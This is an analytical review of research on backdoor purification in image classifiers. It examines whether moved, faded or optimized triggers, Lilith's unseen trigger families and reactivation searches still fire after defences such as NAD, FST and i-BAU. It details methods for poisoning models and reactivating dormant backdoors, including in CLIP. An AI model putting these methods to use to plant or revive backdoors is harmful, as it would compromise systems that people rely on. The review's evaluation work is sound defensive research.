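Many different triggers can activate a working backdoor. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers repeatedly searched for triggers from random starting points on a CIFAR-10 model with a 3×3 trigger. The searches produced a continuous range of working 3×3 patterns. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Kolter, 2020) describes a way to make working triggers for a poisoned classifier without knowing the original. A person looks at images that an algorithm has altered to mislead the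 classifier, then picks out colours or cuts out pieces to use as triggers. Both results are from models that had not been purified.

If a defender unlearns a large, diffuse pattern and a small patch in the corner then stops working, the effect has spread to a very different trigger. This makes it more plausible that a moved or faded copy of the patch would fail too. But the result shows an effect on only one other trigger, and the patch's attack success rate could fall while stronger variants of it still work. MESA, also listed by Dunnett and colleagues, addresses this by modelling a range of working patterns instead of looking for one.

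Lin and colleagues tried to make Neural Cleanse cover more than one opacity by requiring the reconstructed trigger to also work when it was fainter. For a model trained at an opacity of 0.5, this cut the reconstructed trigger's total opacity from 166 to 88, which probably made it closer to a small patch. However, the search also found smaller patterns for the other classes, so the target class stood out less. The anomaly index fell from 26 to 9.9 for that model, and from 44 to 0.5 for one trained at 0.6. With the usual threshold of 2, a defender would have accepted the second model as clean. The method also requires the defender to know which opacity the attacker chose. The researchers used it for detection and did not unlearn the triggers.

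### Tests of moved, resized and faded triggers

Researchers could easily test this directly by choosing a set of variants before purification, such as the training trigger moved by three pixels, doubled in width or raised to full opacity. After purifying the model, they would measure the ASR of the training trigger and of each variant. A brief search found no such test for any of the four kinds of purification, and this is the central gap in the evidence. One may still exist, perhaps in the appendix of a paper on another subject.

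Existing studies cover half of the test each. Lin and colleagues varied the opacity and size of triggers but did not purify the models.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* does include purified models. It reports that fine-tuning, NAD and a method called BAN reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance, but that other triggers had an ASR of more than 90% after purification. The researchers found those triggers by optimization, which can exploit any weakness in a model, so the result doesn't show whether a purified model would respond to the original patch moved three pixels to the left.

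Attacks that use a different trigger for each picture provide some indirect evidence. Dunnett and colleagues classify nine well-known attacks, and in five of them the trigger depends on the picture. One of these, the input-aware attack, adds a small patch whose pattern, position and size can vary. When researchers test a purified model against this attack, many of the exact triggers are new to the model, so a low ASR shows that purification worked across a range of triggers. But such attacks also expose the model to a similar range during poisoning, so they don't test triggers outside that range, such as an opaque copy of a trigger that was always faint in training, or a patch in a corner where it never appeared.

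One reason for the gap may be that a variant seems unlikely to succeed where the training trigger fails. Another is how researchers usually evaluate defenses. According to Abad and colleagues, most evaluations use simple, visible patches, and more than 73% of the defenses they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Researchers almost never test a defense against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. Making a trigger more opaque is one of the easiest ways to adapt, since the attacker only has to stamp the test image differently. The benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues varied the attack, the dataset, the network and the share of poisoned images, but it did not change the trigger after training.

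The missing experiment would take little new work, because Lin and colleagues have published the code for their opacity and size tests, and other researchers could add a purification step between training and testing. Models trained on faint triggers would be the most interesting to test, because their triggers can be made much more opaque. If the trigger was already opaque in training, researchers would have to vary its size, contrast or position instead.

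### Lilith's family of unseen triggers

*Lilith*, from July 2026, comes closer to a direct test because its triggers were prepared before the defended models were tested. The attacker poisons the training data with a single trigger and later uses a family of related triggers that were never in that data. The attacker can't see or control the victim's model and has to prepare the triggers with a separate model and separate images.

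The researchers measured how much weaker the unseen triggers were with the trigger generalization gap:

gap = ASR of the training trigger − average ASR of the family

The gap is set to zero if the family does better than the training trigger. The following results are for undefended models with 1% of the training images poisoned. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Dataset | Training trigger, ResNet-18 (ASR, %) | Family, ResNet-18 (ASR, %) | Gap (points) | Training trigger, ViT (ASR, %) | Family, ViT (ASR, %) | Gap (points) |
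|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 2.4 | 97.3 | 95.0 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 97.2 | 94.1 | 3.1 | 96.4 | 93.0 | 3.4 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 99.7 | 98.9 | 0.8 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 0.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.5 | 98.1 | 0.4 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 1.9 |

The unseen triggers worked almost as well as the training trigger in all 75 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate. The average ASR of the family was never below 90%, and the largest gap was 5.4 points, for a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was at most 5.3 points lower than for an unpoisoned model. The triggers were also faint. In the examples shown, the largest change to any pixel averaged about 27 on a scale from 0 to 255.

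The triggers' success depended on how the attacker chose them. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's chosen triggers had an average ASR of 97.1%, while random changes to the training trigger within the same limits averaged 75.0% and varied much more. Changes outside those limits averaged 10.1%. The researchers describe this as close to chance, but it would be chance level only if the test included images from the target class, which their definition of ASR excludes.

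The researchers tested the attack against several defenses, including NAD and other methods that change a trained model. Defenses that repair input images generally left a higher family ASR but reduced clean accuracy only slightly. FST, SSL-Cleanse and DBD lowered the family ASR more, but often reduced accuracy more too. FST is a fine-tuning method that shifts the final layer's weights, and SSL-Cleanse removes backdoors from networks trained without labels. DBD isn't purification, because it changes how a model is trained on poisoned data.

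The discussion of these results in *Lilith* ranks the defenses but gives no percentages, so it is unclear how large the gap was after each one. The ranking suggests that purification can work against triggers that were in neither the poisoned data nor the purification data. It doesn't show whether the weaker methods removed only the training trigger or left that trigger working too.

The gap is also a poor measure for purified models. Suppose purification reduces the training trigger's ASR to 2% but leaves the family's at 60%. Defenders should worry about this case most, but the gap would be zero because the measure sets negative values to zero. It would also be zero if both ASRs were 2%. Anyone using the measure on purified models should therefore report both ASRs, or at least let the gap be negative.

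Averaging over the family can also hide a trigger that still works. If one of five triggers works on every picture and the other four never work, the average ASR is 20%, but an attacker who knows which trigger works has an ASR of 100%. This hardly matters for the undefended models, because the standard deviation between triggers was never more than 4.7 points. The triggers might differ much more after purification, in which case the highest ASR in the family would be as important as the average.

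An ordinary patch may behave differently. The attacker in *Lilith* optimized the training trigger so that related patterns would also work, and kept only patterns that seemed likely to do so. *Lilith* also trained models, without a defense, on the usual triggers of other attacks and tested them on unseen trigger families with comparable changes. Most of these attacks had a high ASR with their own trigger but lost more of it than Lilith did when the trigger changed. If FST can suppress triggers chosen for their ability to generalize, it might also suppress a moved or enlarged patch, but the two kinds of trigger may depend on different features of the network.

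## Can a search find new triggers for a purified model?

A search can usually find new triggers for a purified model. In three studies, searches found small pixel changes that made purified models assign most test pictures to the target class, even though the original trigger had almost stopped working. But similar searches also succeed on many models that never had a backdoor, so success alone doesn't show that a backdoor survived purification.

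The attacker in *Lilith* prepared triggers without access to the defended model. An optimized trigger is made using the model itself, by a program that makes small changes to a picture and keeps those that raise the model's score for the target class. Researchers limit how much each pixel value may change. In these studies, the limit ranges from 8 to 32 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

### Two explanations for a successful search

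Suppose a purified model correctly labels a picture of a cat stamped with the trigger, but labels it "airplane", the target class, after a program adds a faint pattern. Purification may have only weakened the backdoor, so that the trigger and the pattern together can still activate it. Or the pattern may be an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Almost any standard image classifier is vulnerable to these, and a search can usually find one that produces a particular wrong label.

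Running the same test on a control model, which has the same design but was trained without poisoned data, helps to separate these explanations. If the search succeeds on 90% of pictures with the purified model but only 10% with the control, something about the purified model makes it more vulnerable, and the backdoor is the likely cause. If the search succeeds on 90% with both, the result is not evidence of a backdoor.

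### How often searches succeed on purified models

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for one faint pattern that would reactivate the backdoor when added to any picture containing the original trigger. They backdoored CIFAR-10 models with seven attacks and treated each model with six purification methods. The pattern could change a pixel by at most 5% of its range, or about 13 steps out of 255. One version of the search used the model's weights, and another used only its output scores.

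The average results over the seven attacks were as follows (ASR in percent):

| Purification method | Original trigger | With added pattern, search using weights | With added pattern, search using scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| NAD | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 |
| i-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| FT-SAM | 4.3 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |

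i-BAU and SAU train a model to resist misleading changes that a search has found, and FT-SAM is a modified form of fine-tuning.

Purification failed on some of these models. Neural Cleanse left the ASR of four attacks unchanged, at 97% or more, presumably because it found no trigger to unlearn. But for the ordinary patch, all six methods lowered the ASR to between 1.3% and 4.5%, and the added pattern raised it again to between 93% and 98%. The lower average for i-BAU comes from the input-aware attack alone, where the pattern raised the ASR to only 22%.

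The same team found a similar rise in CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR rose from 57% with the original trigger to 92% with the new one. After CleanCLIP, a purification method for such models, it rose from 27% to 80%. Fine-tuning had not removed much of the backdoor, since the original trigger still worked 57% of the time.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained a copy of the purified model to respond to the trigger. They then computed a separate change for each picture, of at most 16 steps per pixel, to make the purified model's scores resemble those of the copy. They call this a query-based test, although it also relies on the retrained copy.

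On CIFAR-10, the search raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points across four attacks and five purification methods. The original triggers averaged about 2% after purification in the same setting, so the new average must be about 68%.

The searches in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* started from clean pictures, without the original trigger. They also computed a separate change for each picture. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows (ASR in percent):

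| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Optimized triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Optimized triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 white patch | 12 | 81 | 9 | 63 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 9 | 87 | 8 | 79 |
| WaNet | 9 | 82 | 10 | 68 |
| Input-aware | 21 | 74 | 10 | 85 |

BAN fine-tunes a model while deliberately disturbing its neurons. As in Lin and colleagues' tests, an ASR of about 10% is chance level here. According to the paper's introduction, optimized triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after purification, but none of the BAN or NAD results is that high.

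The size of the changes in this test is uncertain. The appendix gives a default limit of 8 steps per pixel, while the main text gives 32 for the main experiments. The larger limit seems more likely, because similar searches at 8 steps rarely succeeded against input-aware backdoors in the same study, even before purification. Success rates of 74% and 85% after purification would be surprising at that limit.

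Zhu and colleagues' pattern works on many pictures, as an ordinary trigger does, but a change computed for one picture and one model can't be printed on a sticker or prepared in advance. The researchers who ran the BAN and NAD tests acknowledge this, and say that a single pattern that worked across many pictures and models would be the strongest evidence for their view.

### The same search on clean-trained models

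Of the three studies, the one by Zhu and colleagues has the most useful control. They ran their search on clean-trained models as well, with these average results (ASR in percent):

| Dataset and network | Clean-trained, using weights | Purified, using weights | Clean-trained, scores only | Purified, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
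| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| German road signs, ResNet-18 | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the setting of the headline results, the search that used weights succeeded on 94% of pictures with purified models and 85% with clean-trained models, which have no backdoor to reactivate. Most of the success on purified models can therefore be explained without a remaining backdoor. The search did fail less often on purified models, on 6% of pictures compared with about 15% for clean-trained ones. TinyImageNet gives much stronger evidence of a remaining backdoor, with a gap of 31 percentage points between purified and clean-trained models.

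The purified averages also include the four models that Neural Cleanse left unchanged. Without them, the CIFAR-10 average for ResNet-18 falls only slightly, to 93.3%, when the search uses weights. When the search uses only scores, the average falls to 56.4%, just below the clean-trained models' 57.0%, so an attacker who could see only the scores would have found these purified models no easier to mislead than clean ones.

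That comparison may reflect the search more than the models. For example, NAD left the blended trigger with an ASR of 48%, but the scores-only search added a pattern that lowered it to 14%. Since the search can weaken a trigger that still partly works, it may also miss a backdoor.

Even a clear gap between purified and clean-trained models could come from purification itself, which changes a model's weights using a small set of images and might make it easier to mislead in general. One could check by purifying a clean-trained model with the same method and running the same search on it. If it proved as vulnerable as the purified backdoored model, purification would be the likely cause rather than the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test.

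Min and colleagues found that the simplest version of their search also worked on a clean-trained model, so they penalized changes that fooled a model that had thoroughly unlearned the trigger. With this penalty, the changes still worked on purified models but rarely on the clean-trained one. The researchers conclude that these changes are not typical adversarial ones and show what is needed to reactivate the backdoor.

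The low rate on the clean-trained model is partly a result of the penalty, though. The search selected changes that would fail on a model without a working backdoor, so their failure on another such model is not very surprising. The result does show that some changes fool purified models but not the clean-trained one. But clean-trained models also differ from each other, and a similar search might find changes that fool one and not another. Repeating the test on two clean-trained models would show how much selectivity to expect without any backdoor.

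Min and colleagues also point out that their changes had little effect on pictures without the original trigger. This too is partly a result of how the program that computes the changes was trained. It was trained on both clean and triggered pictures, and the retrained copy it imitated was supposed to label the clean ones correctly. The program could therefore learn to produce harmless changes for clean pictures.

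*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* has no comparable control, because its researchers did not run the search on clean-trained models in either the main experiments or the appendices. They did stamp the original triggers on clean-trained models, found success rates near chance, and concluded that these models have no built-in backdoor region. The 63% to 87% after BAN and NAD might be far above what the search would achieve on a clean-trained model, or close to it. The 85% that Zhu and colleagues measured suggests that it could be close, especially as a search has more freedom when it can fit each change to a single picture.

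### Searching with and without the backdoor as a guide

The same researchers tried to rule out ordinary adversarial examples in another way. They designed a search that raises the target class's score and steers the network's internal responses the way the original trigger does. For comparison, they ran an ordinary targeted search, which only raises the score.

On unpurified ResNet-18 models, the two searches had the following success rates when each pixel could move by up to 32 steps (in percent):

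| Dataset | Search | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Guided | 99.8 | 99.5 | 100 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 98.4 | 95.5 | 99.2 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Guided | 96.3 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 80.0 |
| TinyImageNet | Ordinary | 93.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 68.8 |
| TinyImageNet | Guided | 89.5 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 63.4 |

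The ordinary search did at least as well in all 12 cases, apparently with a tenth as many steps. This is expected, because a search with two aims can't optimize fully for the first. But it also means that knowledge of the backdoor gave the guided search no visible advantage. Such guidance might be expected to help if the backdoor were a much easier way to reach the target class than any other.

The researchers instead argue that the region of internal responses that the backdoor uses is so large that both searches end up in it. This is possible, but success rates can't show whether this happened or both searches found ordinary adversarial examples.

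They also ran searches that accepted any wrong label, and the target class was among the least common outcomes. For a WaNet model on CIFAR-10, only about 1% of the changed pictures received that label. If poisoning had made the target class unusually easy to reach from most pictures, many of the errors should have fallen there. The researchers infer that the backdoor region is present but far from most pictures, and that a search has to target it specifically.

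A visible trigger would be harder to dismiss as ordinary adversarial noise. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter made unpurified poisoned classifiers resistant to small pixel changes. A search on a classifier with this resistance produces changes that look meaningful to people, and here the changes contained recognizable parts of the backdoor's pattern. Colours or patches taken from them worked at least as well as the original trigger on ImageNet and on TrojAI, a public collection of poisoned models. To show that a backdoor can still respond to such triggers after purification, researchers would have to repeat the procedure on purified models and check that the patches fail on clean-trained ones.

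### Changes that work on several purified models

An optimized trigger that works on one purified model may also work on another. Min and colleagues computed changes for one purification method and tested them on models purified by the others. The average ASR was 32%, about half the average on the models the changes were computed for. Zhu and colleagues report higher averages, from 70% to more than 99%, for patterns computed on several purified models together. However, their seven results for FT-SAM in this test are identical to those for i-BAU in the main test, which looks like a copying error.

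One explanation is that the purified models all contain remains of the same backdoor. But adversarial examples also often work on more than one network, particularly when the networks are similar. Models made by purifying one backdoored model in different ways still share many features unrelated to the trigger. Clean-trained models with a common starting point would be a suitable comparison.

### Measuring what remains of the backdoor

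A more direct approach is to look for the backdoor inside the purified network. Zhu and colleagues propose the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares how three models respond to the same triggered pictures. The models are the backdoored one, the purified one and a clean-trained one. The calculation has three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose responses change most when the trigger is present.
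2. Measure how similar the responses of the corresponding neurons in the purified model are to those in the backdoored model. Call this similarity S(purified). Do the same for the clean-trained model to get S(clean).
3. Rescale the result so that the clean-trained model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, and average it over all layers.

For one layer, the rescaled value is:

(S(purified) − S(clean)) / (1 − S(clean))

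If S(clean) is 0.4 and S(purified) is 0.85, for example, the value is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. The definition sets the value to 0 for clean-trained models and 1 for backdoored models, so only the purified models' values are measurements. Zhu and colleagues plot these values and describe them as high even where the ASR is close to zero. The values were relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, and notably high for FST.

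They conclude that the backdoor is dormant rather than gone. But a purified model starts with the backdoored model's weights, and fine-tuning may change most of them only a little. Its neurons would then resemble those of the backdoored model whether or not they still had anything to do with the backdoor. The clean-trained model doesn't start with those weights, so it is a poor zero point. Calculating the same coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger would help. If it were just as high for them, it would mainly reflect the shared starting weights.

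FST illustrates the problem because it works mostly on the final layer and may leave the earlier responses largely unchanged, which almost guarantees a high coefficient. The purified model may still detect the trigger in its early layers but no longer link it to the target class. The 96.5% for FST in the weight-based search suggests that this link may be easy to restore.

For most attacks, the coefficient was strongly correlated with the success of the search across the six purification methods, which is some evidence that it measures something relevant. But each correlation uses only six points. For four of the seven attacks, one of those points is the model that Neural Cleanse apparently left unpurified, with a coefficient at or near 1, and a single point like that can produce much of a correlation.

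In slides for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Zhu and colleagues also compare their altered trigger with a general adversarial pattern, found by a search that doesn't start from the original trigger. They report that the altered trigger activates the model in much the same way as the original, while the general pattern does not, and that starting from the original trigger makes the search easier and faster. The similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the altered trigger is the original plus a small change. The easier search is better evidence, since it suggests that the original trigger still has some effect on the model. This evidence would be stronger if starting from the original trigger did not also help the search on clean-trained models.

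Min and colleagues instead mixed the weights of each purified model with those of the backdoored model it came from, in varying proportions, and measured the ASR of the original trigger. For most methods, the ASR had risen by more than 20 percentage points by the time the backdoored model's share was somewhat above half. For exact purification, which is unlearning with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until that share exceeded about 80%. Adversarial examples can't explain this difference, because the test involves no search. The result suggests that ordinary purification moves a model less far from its backdoored state than exact purification does, though mixing in the old weights also reintroduces the backdoor.

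In a related test, the same team changed the weights rather than the trigger, briefly retraining purified models on a small set of images that included a few triggered ones. For ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, the ASR returned to between 55% and 100% after the five ordinary methods but stayed below 10% after exact purification and after the team's own method, PAM. PAM unlearns reconstructed triggers while pushing the weights further from those of the backdoored model. A model that resists this retraining may not resist a search for new triggers. The query-based test can't show whether an exactly purified model would, because its penalty steered the search away from changes that fooled that model.

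### The backdoor direction

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes the trigger's effect as a movement in one direction. Just before its final layer, each network in that study summarizes a picture as 512 numbers, called features. The researchers averaged the features of correctly labelled clean pictures, then averaged those of the same pictures with the trigger. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

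d = (mean triggered features − mean clean features) / length of that difference

If there were only two features, and they averaged (2, 1) for clean pictures and (5, 5) for triggered ones, the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, would give the direction (0.6, 0.8).

To check that the direction matters, they took 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and moved their features along it in a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor. With no movement, the average probability of the target class was about 7%. It was about 90% at 0.6 of the full shift that the trigger causes, and almost 100% at the full shift. One common direction can therefore reproduce the trigger's effect on many pictures.

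That model had not been purified, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction survives purification. It also doesn't show that the direction is specific to the backdoor. Every classifier, poisoned or not, has directions in its features that lead to each class. In a clean-trained model, moving a cat image's features towards the average for airplane images should also raise the probability of "airplane" to almost 100%.

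The guided search rewards alignment, the researchers' term for the amount of movement along the backdoor direction. They argue that high alignment distinguishes triggers that use the backdoor from arbitrary adversarial examples. In their tests, the guided search always produced higher alignment than the ordinary search, and the difference grew as they gave alignment more weight.

But high alignment doesn't prove that a search has found the backdoor. The guided search's alignment is not independent evidence, because that search rewards alignment. The ordinary search produced similar alignment without rewarding it, which could mean that it found the backdoor, as the researchers believe. But they also found that moving the features along the backdoor direction strongly raises the target class's score and hardly affects the others. Any search for a higher target score is therefore likely to move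 the features that way, whatever route it takes through the earlier layers.

Real pictures of the target class may lie in the same direction. The researchers describe the features of clean pictures as narrowly spread along it when pictures of the target class are excluded, which suggests that the target-class pictures lie further along it. Their definition of the backdoor region has a similar problem, because it includes all features that the final layer assigns to the target class. If the target is "airplane", an ordinary photograph of an airplane falls inside the region. By this definition, a successful targeted search reaches the backdoor region on any model.

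The researchers don't report alignment for purified models, although the claim about surviving backdoors depends on it. They say the direction can be recalculated after purification, but scaling it to a length of 1 discards the size of the trigger's remaining effect. If the trigger moved the features by 10 units before purification and by 0.1 afterwards, both directions would still have a length of 1, and the second might consist mostly of leftover noise.

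A better test would block movement along the backdoor direction in a purified model and then try the optimized triggers again. If the triggers failed, but blocking other directions that lead to the target class had little effect on them, the evidence that the backdoor survived would be much stronger.

### Unlearning the optimized triggers

The same researchers also tried unlearning with the original trigger, which brought that trigger's ASR close to chance for every attack except the input-aware one. Optimized triggers they had found before unlearning often still worked, and a new search afterward found more.

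They then tried to unlearn the optimized triggers instead, which barely worked on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The triggers used for unlearning still had an ASR of 98% for the patch backdoor, 99% for WaNet and 96% for the blended one. For the input-aware backdoor, the ASR was 18% after unlearning, but a new search with the 32-step limit reached 74%.

The researchers attribute this to a broad backdoor region, in which blocking one trigger leaves others available. But ordinary adversarial examples could produce the same pattern. Each trigger is optimized for a single picture, so a model may learn the correct labels for a limited set of changed pictures without becoming more resistant to changes in others. The unlearning was also light, with five passes over data in which a tenth of the pictures had triggers. Running the same unlearning on a clean-trained model would show whether the backdoor contributes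 to the result.

### A trigger at twice its training opacity

Min and colleagues' attack settings include one ordinary trigger variant, so at least one such variant has been tested directly on purified models. They trained their blended backdoor with random noise at an opacity of 0.1 but stamped the test pictures with the same noise at 0.2, though they don't present this as a test of trigger variants.

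The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were as follows (ASR in percent):

| Model | 5% of training images poisoned | 10% of training images poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Not purified | 100 | 100 |
| ANP (pruning) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| i-BAU | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| FT-SAM | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| FST | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| BTI (trigger reconstruction) | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Doubling the opacity was therefore not enough to make the backdoor fire again. Lin and colleagues found that a blended trigger lost about half its success at roughly two thirds of its training opacity. If that also holds here, the unpurified backdoor needed an opacity of about 0.07 to fire on a typical picture. Under the simple opacity model described earlier, if the trigger still fails at 0.2 after purification, the purified model must respond to it at most about a third as strongly as the original did.

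This is good evidence against the simplest way to get around purification, but only for one pattern and one increase in opacity. The researchers don't report the ASR at 0.1 after purification or try a stronger trigger, such as one at 0.5. They also chose the ANP setting to get a low ASR and high clean accuracy, so the ANP result is weaker evidence than the others.

At an opacity of 0.2, the noise can change a pixel by up to 51 steps, about three times the 16-step limit of the query-based search. Yet the search's smaller changes raised the average ASR by 66 percentage points across the four attacks, including this one. For these purified models, the pattern of a change evidently mattered more than its size.

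## How can a backdoor be sensitive to small changes and still survive purification?

A backdoor is sensitive to a kind of change if most triggers altered in that way fail. It survives purification if at least one trigger still works because of what the model learned from the poisoned data. Both can be true of the same model. If an attacker tries 100 altered triggers on a purified model and only one works, the backdoor is very sensitive to those changes, but the attacker can still use the one that works.

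The evidence for the two claims also comes from different tests. Li and colleagues moved a patch in unpurified models, while the searches on purified models could use almost any faint pattern. The failure of a moved patch is therefore weak evidence that a search will fail.

A model that no longer responds to the original trigger may still respond to an altered one, because some variants are stronger than the original, as in the earlier example of fine-tuning and opacity.

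### A threshold model

A simple model with invented numbers extends this idea to other variants. It uses the target margin, which is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The backdoor fires when the margin is positive. On a clean picture, the correct class leads the target class by 8 points, so the margin is −8. The training trigger adds 14 points to the margin, raising it to 6.

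| Model | Trigger | Points added | Target margin | Does the backdoor fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Training trigger | 14 | 6 | yes |
| Backdoored | Shifted copy with 40% of the effect | 5.6 | −2.4 | no |
| Purified (effect halved) | Training trigger | 7 | −1 | no |
| Purified (effect halved) | Shifted copy | 2.8 | −5.2 | no |
| Purified (effect halved) | Variant 1.3 times as strong | 9.1 | 1.1 | yes |

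This backdoor is sensitive to a shift, and it also survives purification. The general formula is:

target margin = r · s · 14 − 8

Here r is the share of the backdoor's response that remains after purification, and s is the variant's strength relative to the training trigger. Before purification, r is 1 and a variant activates the backdoor if s is above 8/14, or about 0.57. After purification, r is 0.5 and s must be above 1.14. The first threshold is fairly realistic, because the patch that Lin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 lost half its success at about 45% to 54% of its training opacity.

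Purification has to reduce r to below 0.57 to stop the training trigger, and to below 0.29 to stop every variant if the attacker can make the trigger up to twice as strong. A purified model with r between these values passes the usual test but still has a usable backdoor.

In practice, the correct class's lead differs from picture to picture. If the leads are spread evenly between 4 and 12 points, a training trigger that adds 7 points still has an ASR of 38%, so the purification would not count as successful. To bring the ASR down to 2%, purification has to cut the trigger's effect to about 4.2 points. A variant 1.3 times as strong then has an ASR of about 18%, and one twice as strong has about 54%. So when the ASR is near zero, slightly stronger variants are less likely to succeed than the single-picture example suggests, but much stronger ones can still succeed.

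In this model, a trigger adds the same number of points to every picture. That would be true if the trigger always shifted the network's final features by the same amount, because the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of those features. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites an earlier argument that an almost perfectly poisoned network implements its backdoor as an affine map, meaning weighted sums plus constants. This gives the assumption only limited support, because a purified network is no longer almost perfectly poisoned.

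*Lilith* presents a similar but more formal model, in which a variant of the trigger is guaranteed to activate the backdoor if its features are close enough to the training trigger's, relative to that trigger's margin. The guarantee requires a positive margin, so it doesn't apply once purification has stopped the training trigger from working.

### General weakening or selective suppression

The threshold example assumes that purification weakens the response to every version of the trigger by about the same factor (general weakening). Afterward, only variants stronger than the training trigger, or closer to the pattern the network learned, can still activate the backdoor. Any variant that works after purification must also have worked before.

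The alternative is selective suppression, in which purification reduces the response to the training trigger but leaves the response to other versions largely intact. Before purification, a copy shifted by one pixel might keep 80% of the original effect, or 11.2 points, which is enough to activate the backdoor. General weakening by half would reduce this to 5.6 points, which is too little, whereas selective suppression would leave it at about 11.2.

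| Trigger tested on the purified model | General weakening | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | fails | fails |
| Weaker variant that worked before purification | fails | may fire |
| Weaker variant that failed before purification | fails | fails |
| Stronger variant | fires if enough of the response remains | may fire even if the training trigger has no effect |

The second row distinguishes the two hypotheses most clearly. A patch shifted so far that it failed before purification is no help, because both hypotheses predict that it will still fail afterward.

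The best available evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who tested a blended trigger at twice its training opacity. This stronger version failed after purification. Selective suppression would have let it keep working, so the result favours general weakening.

The results of searches that added a small change to the original trigger are also consistent with a general weakening of the backdoor. If the trigger still adds 7 points, the change has to add only slightly more than 1, whereas on a clean-trained model it has to add all 8. A powerful search can find a sufficient change in either case, which may be why Zhu and colleagues measured high success rates on both purified and clean-trained CIFAR-10 models.

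Zhu and colleagues also varied how much the search could change each pixel. On purified models, high success rates were hard to reach with small limits, but the rate approached 100% for every purification method once the limit was large enough. Under the threshold model, the most informative limit is one at which the search usually fails on clean-trained models. If the search still succeeded on purified models at that limit, the old trigger would probably be supplying some of the points. Their comparison with clean-trained models tested only one limit, 5% of the pixel range.

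Selective suppression is most plausible after unlearning, because the defender trains the model on particular versions of the trigger. In the retraining test, models resisted relearning the real trigger after exact purification, but the test didn't measure how they would respond to a shifted copy.

Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of exactly purified models with those of models purified in other ways. The trigger still failed in every mixture, so they concluded that the different methods arrive at similar solutions. This is some reason to expect the models to respond similarly to variants of the trigger, but the test used only the trigger that all the methods had already stopped.

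For methods that use only clean images, the evidence therefore favours the general weakening hypothesis, at least when the opacity changes. No one has directly tested either hypothesis for changes in position or size.

### The largest change a trigger tolerates

Another way to study a backdoor's sensitivity is to measure how far a trigger can change before every altered version fails. In *BELT*, Qiu and colleagues call their measure exclusivity. They keep the trigger in place and search for the largest change to its pixel values that still produces the target class:

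exclusivity = 1 − (largest tolerated change / largest possible change)^(R · √N)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. R is the range of values the trigger can take, and N is the number of values in the trigger. The largest possible change moves each value to the farther end of its range, so on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.2 becomes 1 and 0.9 becomes 0.

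The researchers push the trigger towards this extreme while trying to keep the model's prediction on the target class. They repeat the search for 100 triggered pictures and average the results. An exclusivity of 0% means that a trigger can still work after the largest possible change, while 100% means that only the exact trigger works.

Their results for four ordinary attacks were as follows (exclusivity in percent):

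| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | German road signs, VGG-11 | TinyImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 patch | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 1 | 4 | 29 |
| ISSBA (faint noise, different for each picture) | 22 | 23 | 43 |
| Input-aware trigger | 6 | 15 | 38 |

The search never moves the trigger, so the patch's 0% doesn't rule out high sensitivity to position. Exclusivity and the claim that a backdoor survives both depend on the best variant rather than a typical one.

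A pattern this different from the original may also work for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The researchers don't report running the same search on clean-trained models, so it is unclear how much of the tolerance comes from poisoning. The higher values for TinyImageNet are also hard to explain, because the network, image size and number of classes all differ from those in the other tests.

Qiu and colleagues then made backdoors respond to a narrower range of triggers. They added training pictures with a random 20% of the trigger missing and labelled them correctly. On CIFAR-10, this raised the patch's exclusivity from 0% to 85%. It reached 87% when the attacker also controlled training and added another term to the loss.

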